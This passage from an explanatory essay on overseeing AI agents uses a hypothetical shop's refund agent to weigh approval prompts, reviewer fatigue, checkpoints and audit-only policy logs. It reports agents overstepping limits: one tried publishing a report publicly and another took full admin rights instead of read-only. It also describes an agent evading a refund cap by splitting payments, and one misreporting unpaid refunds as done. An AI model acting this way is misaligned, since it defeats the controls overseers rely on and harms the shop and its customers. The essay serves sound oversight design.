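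The result changes far more if an automated reviewer has already passed the call. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added only about 0.6 percentage points to auto mode's catch rate, so with r = 0 again, asking pays only if

L > $1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.0057) ≈ $175,000

By this estimate, even the $50,000 refund isn't worth a minute of the manager's time. But the testers had no information that auto mode lacked. A manager who had just spoken to the customer would know something that isn't in the tool call, so she could add much more than 0.6 points.

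### Each needless prompt weakens the useful ones

So far q has been fixed, but Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, asking about the $50,000 refund is worth $8.50 early in a session and $2.50 after 50 or more prompts.

A needless prompt does more harm than taking up a minute of someone's time. *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, a paper about security software in general, describes every unnecessary interaction as a negative externality, meaning that it harms everything else that needs the same person's attention. Whoever adds the prompt to a product doesn't bear that harm.

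A rough calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose the manager's catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or by 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Each additional prompt then reduces the value of asking about a later $50,000 refund by

0.001 × 0.0024 × $50,000 = $0.12

If ten such refunds are still to come, a needless prompt costs the shop $1 for the manager's time and $1.20 in lost protection. A prompt about a $500 refund would cost $2.20 and prevent less than ten cents of expected loss. The even decline in the manager's attention is a guess, and rest breaks might restore some of it.

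Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same effect on 125 coding actions he had labelled by hand. A model scored each action for risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 prompts, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. The least harm got through when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions. At that level, 42% of the dangerous actions still ran, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action.

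Turan says this follows from the fatigue he assumed and isn't evidence about real people. The 64% doesn't apply to the shop either, because about two thirds of the actions in his study needed approval or blocking. Where one call in 1,000 is harmful, the best share to review is probably much smaller.

Too many prompts can also reduce q to zero, because some users respond by switching them off, as Zhong and colleagues found. With prompts off, a $50,000 mistake goes through along with the trivial ones.

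People already make a rough version of this calculation. Participants told Dissanayake and colleagues that they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their confidence in the AI and their interest in the task. The first three have counterparts in the formula, but interest does not, and a task can be dangerous even if the person overseeing it finds it boring.

### Why certain actions trigger a prompt

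An operator can't estimate p and L for each call, so products use triggers, which are features of a call that suggest p or L is high.

| Trigger | Effect in the model | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Raises L, because nobody can undo the damage | Deleting the only copy of the order records |
| Money | Makes part of L visible in the call | A $50,000 refund |
| Message to an outsider | Raises L, because the shop can't take it back | An email to every customer |
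| Private data | Raises L, partly for people outside the shop | Posting a customer list on a public site |
| New recipient | Raises p | A refund to a card that didn't pay for the order |
| Change of access rights | Raises L, because it covers later actions too | Making a temporary worker an administrator |

Reversibility can matter more than the amount. If the shop could recover 95% of a mistaken $50,000 payment, L would be only $2,500, and asking would be worth 34 cents. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step early in a task limits later corrections, so such a step can be worse than it looks. If the agent deletes the old order records before importing the new ones, L has to include the damage from a failed import.

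Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and judged 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls would trigger about four approval prompts. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An agent at a support desk sends such emails constantly, so the support desk would need a narrower trigger than irreversibility.

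A new recipient makes fraud more likely, although the loss on a $500 refund is the same whoever receives it. If sending the money to an unfamiliar card raises p from one in 1,000 to one in 50, asking is worth $1.36 instead of 7 cents, so it is worthwhile even for a refund that a limit on amounts would let through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) more broadly recommends extra scrutiny for anything an agent hasn't done before in the same setting. It also suggests asking when the agent isn't sure what the user meant.

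The harm from mishandling private data often depends on where the data goes. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A trigger based only on the file would have treated both uploads the same. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether code is going somewhere public, private or trusted.

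The risk of granting access rights is easy to underestimate because the grant does no immediate damage. Another agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode blocked that too. For such a call, L includes any damage that anyone might later do with the role.

Google's built-in safety categories for agents that operate a computer cover many of the same actions, with separate categories for payments, communications, sensitive records and new accounts. Developers can turn some of them off. In Google's example, the category for changes to data is turned off for an agent that archives old log files, which is reasonable because losing an old log file seldom does much harm.

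### When to check on a long task

A prompt before a payment covers one call, but in a longer task, a person might also want to stop the agent partway and check whether it is still on track. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when to do this.

They began by watching eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. A late check therefore means more steps to search and more work to repeat, while frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. For a stretch of steps that ends in a check, the expected time is roughly

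time to check + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find, correct and redo from step m)

where the sum runs over the steps since the last check. The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task. A program works backwards from the final step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once someone has verified step 1, the best schedule checks after steps 2 and 3 and then not until the end.

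Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who monitored simulated agents shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did all three kinds of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The reduction was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and about 2% when it made it in the middle. When the mistake came late, the scheduled checks made the task 4.5% slower.

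The agent made a mistake in every run in this comparison. In a run without mistakes, extra checks can only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller, by an amount that depends on the agent. The researchers assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which only about a third of tasks finish without an error. Many current agents do better, and for them the same model would schedule fewer checks.

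Participants were unreliable judges of when to check. Many considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks there, although agents often got it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model counts only time. The shop can't take back a payment that has left its account, whereas an agent can redo a badly edited image. The researchers suggest that high-stakes actions may need mandatory checks however accurate the agent seems. For the shop, that would mean holding the large refund even if no check is scheduled.

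### Several agents waiting for one person

If the manager supervises several agents, each prompt also delays the others. Wang and colleagues study this problem for agents that lack a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search the company's records, do other work or ask the manager, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

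They measure the cost of sharing that person by comparing two tasks that share one human with the same two tasks when each has its own:

price of sharing = cost together − cost of task 1 alone − cost of task 2 alone

In the simplest case, neither agent has anything else to do and only the human can help. The less urgent task then waits longer, and the extra wait costs its delay cost per period divided by the chance that the human is available. Suppose the manager is available half the time and two refunds are waiting. Delaying one costs the shop $4 per period, and delaying the other costs $1. She should answer the $4 one first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of $2. Adding that to the $1 for her time would triple the cost of the second prompt.

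With more tasks, no ranking that scores each question separately always gives the right order. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is unlikely to be in the records. If only these two are waiting, the human should help A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third task.

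Wang and colleagues turned these prices into a policy and tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Much of that advantage comes from planning each task well. In a further simulation with four tasks, the policy saved only 2.3% compared with one that also planned each task well but ignored the delay to other tasks. The saving rose to 12.1% with 48 tasks. A company with dozens of agents per supervisor should probably account for that delay, though a shop with one agent can ignore it.

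The theory also gives a reason not to judge agents by how rarely they ask. An agent with other work to do can ask early and keep working while it waits. In one worked case, when the agent had one more unit of other work, the chance that the human would have to answer rose from 50% to 75%, because asking immediately became the better plan.

These results apply to questions rather than approvals. In the model, the human always answers correctly and never tires, so the model can't be used to estimate how often she would catch a bad refund. Questions and approval requests still compete for the same attention. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, it offers the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and seeks approval or confirmation in 11%.

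### What the formula leaves out

The formula values each call separately. But Hossain and colleagues showed how a harmless-looking step can complete a task the user had forbidden, and small refunds can add up to a large loss. Asking about one of a hundred $500 refunds appears to be worth 7 cents, but if the same false instruction caused them all, asking once about the whole batch would be worth $6.80. The shop therefore also needs a trigger for approval based on the running total of refunds.

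Some decisions belong to a person even when a mistake would do almost no harm. Google's sample instructions forbid an agent to accept terms of service, privacy policies or cookie banners on its own. Accepting a cookie banner requires the user's agreement, and an agent that correctly guesses her choice still hasn't obtained it. That is a reason to ask even though few people would lose money over a cookie banner and the formula would therefore weigh against asking. A low catch rate doesn't change this, because the purpose of asking is to get the user's agreement rather than to catch errors.

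Similarly, if the law requires a person to confirm an action, a company can't skip the confirmation even if it costs more than it saves. The company can use the formula only to decide which other actions to ask about.

L also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the agent sends one customer's medical details to another. The shop might pay $500 in compensation, while the customer might lose a job or a relationship. A shop that counted only its own loss would conclude that the prompt isn't worth a dollar. Including the customer's loss is fairer, but any figure for it would be largely invented.

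For losses that are hard to price or too large to bear, an average is a poor guide. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 million loss that would close the shop. Asking the manager would be worth 68 cents, so the formula says to go ahead. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on remembered information, adds a separate limit on the chance of a large loss. The agent may proceed only if

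expected loss ≤ min(δ, κ) and P(loss > δ) ≤ ε

where κ is the cost of not acting, δ is the size at which a loss counts as large, and ε is the highest acceptable chance of one. If the shop set δ at $1 million and ε at one in ten million, the action would fail the test however small its expected loss.

When the test fails, the default under the rule is to hold back, which is safer than relying on a prompt. A manager with a catch rate of 13.6% would lower the chance of ruin only from 1 in a million to 0.86 in a million, still far above the limit. The shop would need a deny rule or a way to make the loss recoverable, such as a backup the agent can't delete.

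## What an audit-only log says about enforcement

Suppose the shop runs a new rule in audit-only mode for two weeks, and the log shows no decision flips, meaning the rule would not have changed the verdict on any call. AWS tells its customers that "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic". That is true of the calls in the log, but the shop needs to know about the calls its agent will make once the rule can block them.

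No published study appears to have used a working agent's audit-only log to predict the effects of enforcement, then enforced the rules and checked the prediction. Researchers have measured how agents respond to refusals in simulated tasks. The points below about approvals, interacting rules and rare events are based mainly on product documentation and arithmetic.

### What the log gets right

A fixed rule gives the same verdict in audit-only mode as in enforcement, as long as the engine has the same facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) checked 2,975 recorded calls after the fact and again as if each were about to run, and every verdict matched. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) replayed 7,720 decisions that its rule checker had made live and reproduced them all.

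Silent logging also doesn't seem to change what an agent does. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models tasks that tempted them to make forbidden calls, with no monitoring, with logging only and with enforcement. For each model, the share of runs with a forbidden attempt differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between no monitoring and logging only, which could be chance. The log is therefore a fair record of what an agent does when nothing stops it.

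They found no detectable difference under enforcement either. But they counted a run as unsafe from its first forbidden attempt, before the agent had met any refusal it could react to. The result therefore doesn't show whether the log predicts what agents do after a refusal.

### After the first refusal

Suppose the shop is trying out two rules, one that refuses refunds above $500 and one that refuses emails promising a customer more than $500. The agent settles a complaint about a $600 order in six steps:

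| Step | Audit-only mode | Enforced; the agent stops and asks | Enforced; the agent finds a way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the complaint | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 2. Look up the order | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 3. Refund $600 | Runs; would-be refusal | Refused | Refused; the agent pays $300 twice |
| 4. Mark the order as refunded | Runs | Never requested | Runs |
| 5. Email the customer about the $600 | Runs; would-be refusal | Never requested | Refused; the agent leaves out the amount |
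| 6. Close the complaint | Runs | Never requested | Runs |

The log contains six calls, including two that enforcement would have refused. Under enforcement, an agent that stops to ask makes three calls and gets one refusal. An agent that evades the rule with $300 refunds makes nine calls and gets two refusals, and the customer still gets $600. The log contains no $300 refunds, so a reader can't tell from it that the rule is this easy to evade. A careless agent might also mark the order as refunded and close the complaint without having paid anything. The same two calls appear in the log, but they were correct there because the refund had gone through.

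An audit-only log is a reliable guide to what would happen under enforcement only up to the first call in each session that would have been refused. The share of sessions with at least one such call is therefore a better forecast than the total number of such calls.

Linux administrators met the same problem with SELinux. In an example from Red Hat's guide, a program lacks permission to read a directory. Under enforcement the program may stop there, but in permissive mode it goes on to read the files inside, which adds more denials to the log. A post on the Fedora SELinux mailing list warns that many of these messages would never appear under enforcement. It adds that permissive mode reports only a program's first violation on a given object, so the log can also undercount violations.

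Agents are less predictable than ordinary programs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent's action was the same in both runs only 28% of the time. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but a refusal also blocks the agent's chosen action, so it may change what the agent does next.

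The response also depends on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that refused questions its sources couldn't answer. For three agents, the average share of such questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. If the shop changes its agent's model, the same rule could have quite different effects, even if the log looks the same.

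The action an agent tries after a refusal is sometimes worse than the one that was refused. The agent at Anthropic that tried to publish a report on a public site did so only after its upload to an internal drive had failed. If the upload had succeeded, the log would have contained no attempt to publish the report.

### A forecast beside the real refusals

Sankar and colleagues came closest to testing the forecast. They ran five small Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks, once without enforcement and twice with it. In one enforced run, the agent received only a notice that its call hadn't run. In the other, the notice also named the broken rule and included a hint. The researchers also checked the run without enforcement against the same rules afterwards, much as an audit-only log would.

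| Problem with the call | Would-be refusals in the unguarded run | Refusals under enforcement, average of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool or arguments | 312 | 276 |
| Wrong state, such as a flight that has left | 36 | 79 |
| Missing earlier step | 187 | 124 |
| No authority or consent | 13 | 286 |
| Forbidden outright | 40 | 157 |

(A call can count in more than one row. The averages leave out 164 calls that only two unusually strict rules stopped, because the unguarded count excludes those rules.)

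The forecast is roughly right for invalid calls and badly wrong for authority and consent. Much of that error arose because the checker couldn't verify consent after the fact, and 338 of the 572 refusals behind the 286 were for changes the customer hadn't confirmed. Repeated attempts also added to the refusals. The agent's next attempt was the identical call after 30% of refusals without an explanation and 22% of refusals with one. The simulated customers also behaved differently from run to run, so the table can't show how much each cause contributed.

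The unguarded run also could not have shown how many tasks the agents would still complete under enforcement. They completed 72.7% without enforcement, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explained refusals, though the drop from 72.7% to 70.9% could be chance. The wording of a refusal may therefore affect how much work a rule disrupts, and agents in audit-only mode never receive refusals.

In another set of simulated tasks, Sankar and colleagues started both runs from the same state and removed the deliberate randomness from the models' choices, but about 17% of pairs still differed before any refusal. In the matching pairs, 76% of sessions on ordinary tasks contained a call the rules would stop, largely because the rules gave the agents read-only access. An audit-only log could have provided that figure, but not the fall in completion of ordinary tasks when the rules were enforced, from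 60.2% to 24.3% across the same six kinds of application.

### Prompts that nobody answers

In audit-only mode, calls that need approval run immediately, so the log shows how many approval prompts there would have been but not how approvers would have answered them. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a function that checks recorded calls against a set of rules without running any approval handlers. The function lists both outright refusals and calls that need approval as "blocked", although an approver might have allowed all of the latter.

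Older products have the same limit. Microsoft's report-only mode for sign-in rules can record "User action required", but it doesn't prompt the user. Directions on Microsoft (2025) notes that report-only mode can't fully evaluate such rules.

If the shop's log shows forty would-be holds in two weeks, the manager can expect about forty prompts. The log doesn't show how many refunds she would refuse, or whether she would read the fortieth request as carefully as the first. The number of prompts could also change, because a customer whose refund is waiting may write again, and the agent may then request the refund a second time.

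The times in the log help estimate how long customers would wait for approval. If twelve of the forty refunds came in after the manager had left on a Friday, those customers would have waited until Monday. The times also show whether the prompts would have been bunched together. Forty prompts in two weeks is an average of four per working day, but thirty of them might have come on one morning, after a faulty batch of lamps.

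The shop could show the manager the logged refunds and ask which ones she would have refused. That would give a rough refusal rate, though she would be answering with no customer waiting and no money at stake.

An automated check can miss calls that would have needed approval. In an example from AI Agent Assembly, software runs an agent in observe mode whenever a developer proposes a change, and rejects the change if the log shows a call that would have been denied. Because the check counts only denials, a new rule that required approval for every command would pass, but under enforcement it would stop the agent at its first command.

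### Rules that change each other's effects

AgentCore's flip counts compare each trial rule only with the active rules, which matters for the shop's two gift-card rules, a `permit` for all gift cards and a `forbid` for those above $100. No active rule permits gift cards, so the engine would reach these verdicts:

| Rules in force | $50 gift card | $200 gift card |
|---|---|---|
| Active rules only | Refused | Refused |
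| Active rules and the `permit` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Active rules and the `forbid` | Refused | Refused |
| Active rules and both | Allowed | Refused |

If the agent requests 100 gift cards during the trial, 30 of them above $100, the log records 100 flips for the `permit` and none for the `forbid`. Once the shop enforces both rules, as it plans to (the fourth row of the table), only 70 gift cards would go through, because the `forbid` would stop the 30 above $100. Someone reading the counts would expect all 100 to go through, because each count shows the effect of enforcing one rule alone (the second and third rows).

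Overlapping `forbid` rules cause the opposite error. Suppose a limit on amounts would have stopped 40 refunds and a rule against unfamiliar cards would have stopped 25, with 15 caught by both. The flip counts add up to 65, but enforcing both rules would have stopped only 50 refunds.

Overlap is more dangerous when the shop removes rules. If it moves either the amount limit or the card rule to log-only mode while the other stays active, the log records no flips for the 15 shared refunds. An administrator who had seen only large refunds to unfamiliar cards could test each rule this way, find no flips in either trial, and conclude that both were redundant. Deleting both would let all those refunds through.

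Microsoft tells administrators with several report-only policies to understand the policies' combined impact as well as the impact of each one. For the gift cards, that means evaluating all the proposed policies together.

### How long a quiet log has to be

If each call has the same independent chance *p* of a flip, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a completely quiet log is

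p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Drug-safety specialists use the same approximation for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls it the "rule of 3" and stresses that seeing no cases doesn't mean there is no risk.

No flips in 3,000 calls is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a flip rate as high as 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day could have ten refused every day. The 3,000 calls would cover only about seven hours of that agent's work.

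| Flip rate to rule out | Calls needed without a flip | Time at 10,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| One a day | 30,000 | 3 days |
| One a week | 210,000 | 3 weeks |
| One every 30 days | 900,000 | 90 days |

If call volume is steady, a period without flips, however long, is compatible with up to about three flips in the next period of the same length. Whether that matters depends on the call. Three customers waiting an extra day for a refund is a small problem, but three failed renewals of the shop's domain name would be a serious one.

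Real calls aren't independent, so the log is weaker evidence than the formula implies. If the 3,000 calls came from 100 sessions, and a flip depends mostly on what the customer wants, counting sessions is safer than counting calls. Seeing no flips in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate of about 3% of sessions. The formula also works only if next month is like this one. A trial in early November would miss the rise in returns after Christmas.

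A log with no matches can also mean that the rule is broken. If someone wrote the $500 limit as 50000, thinking in cents, but the refund tool reports dollars, the rule wouldn't match until the agent tried to refund more than $50,000. The shop can check this by sending a $600 refund through a test copy of the system and seeing whether the rule matches.

### Replaying recorded calls

Replaying old calls through the complete set of proposed rules shows how the rules combine, which separate flip counts can't. If the shop has kept six months of records, the replay can also cover a much longer period than a two-week trial. Each record has to include the facts as they stood when the agent made the call. For example, a rule about frozen accounts could give the wrong verdict if the replay used today's account status.

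The records cover only the tasks people gave the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that work someone rejected before it entered the queue doesn't appear in any replay. If staff have always handled wholesale refunds by hand, the replay won't show how a $500 limit would affect those refunds.

A fuller replay runs the agent again and feeds it the recorded tool results. This can go wrong even without refusals. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that makes the same two lookups in a different order and gets the wrong result for each, because the replay returns results in their recorded order. The fix there is to match each result to the call's arguments. But a refusal is likely to lead the agent to make a call it didn't make in the original run, and no recorded result will match that call.

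*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recording stops matching the live run when a different model takes over a coding task partway through. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still matched. When the same model was rerun, 27% matched for one model and 74% for the other, so some of the mismatch was ordinary variation. In all five cases where either the replay or the live run succeeded, the replay got the result wrong. Changing the model is a bigger intervention than refusing one call, so this is only an analogy.

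*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared a related kind of forecast with real use at OpenAI. A new model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, and the results were used to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. These forecasts covered single replies from a new model, not the effects of a new rule, so forecasting how a long task would continue after a refusal is probably harder.

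### Enforcing in a sandbox

The shop can test enforcement in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. When the rules refuse a call there, the shop can see whether the agent splits the refund, repeats the call or asks for help. Managers can also answer the approval prompts, which gives some idea of how much delay approvals would add.

Sankar and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found an effect that a count of refusals would not have shown. Bare refusals lowered the completion rate for retail tasks by 8.6 percentage points but changed it by less than one point for airline and telecom tasks.

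A sandbox can only test what its stand-ins for real tools reproduce. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that simulates customer-service conversations before it shows a new agent to customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the simulation caught failed tool calls. But tools that change anything return invented responses, so the simulation doesn't test delays and side effects in the real systems. At the shop, an invented "refund paid" wouldn't reveal that the real payment service takes two minutes and the agent gives up after one.

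Some "dry-run" settings are no use for predicting the effects of enforcement. With ai-tool-guard's global dry run, every tool returns a placeholder, even read-only tools. An agent that looks up an order gets no order back, so its next call is little evidence of what it would do in real work.

### Enforcing for a random share of sessions

To measure the effect on real customers, the shop could enforce the rule in a random tenth of sessions and only log its decisions in the rest. Because the sessions are chosen at random, any difference in completed tasks, complaints or refunds beyond normal variation is probably due to enforcement. This comparison includes the effects of what the agent does after a refusal and how real approvers answer.

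The shop should assign whole sessions at random, not single calls. If it assigned each call separately, an agent that repeated a refused call would probably get it through on the second attempt. In AI Agent Assembly's gateway, an agent's start-up code can choose the mode, so a developer could have that code pick one at random for each session.

The shop would need about 1,800 sessions in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the task completion rate from 90% to 87%. Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures would take far more sessions.

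A small share also gives a poor estimate of fatigue. If the manager gets four prompts a week during the test, her answers don't show how she would handle forty. The shop can raise the share in stages and see whether her decisions change. It can also mix in a few refunds it already knows are bad to measure how many she catches.

The sessions without enforcement remain unprotected, so this test doesn't suit rules against irreversible harm. The shop would do better to enforce those rules in every session and rely on replay and a sandbox to find mistakes.

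### Promoting one rule at a time

If the shop promotes five rules on Monday and complaints double by Friday, it can't tell which rule is responsible. Promoting them one at a time makes the cause easier to find. After each promotion, AgentCore compares the remaining trial rules with the new active set. A change over time is still weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because a holiday sale in the same week could also double the complaints.

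The shop should promote the gift card `forbid` before the `permit`. If the `permit` took effect first, the agent could issue a gift card for any amount until the `forbid` was also active. Someone going by the flip counts alone would start with the `permit`, because the `forbid` had a count of zero throughout the trial and so appears to do nothing.
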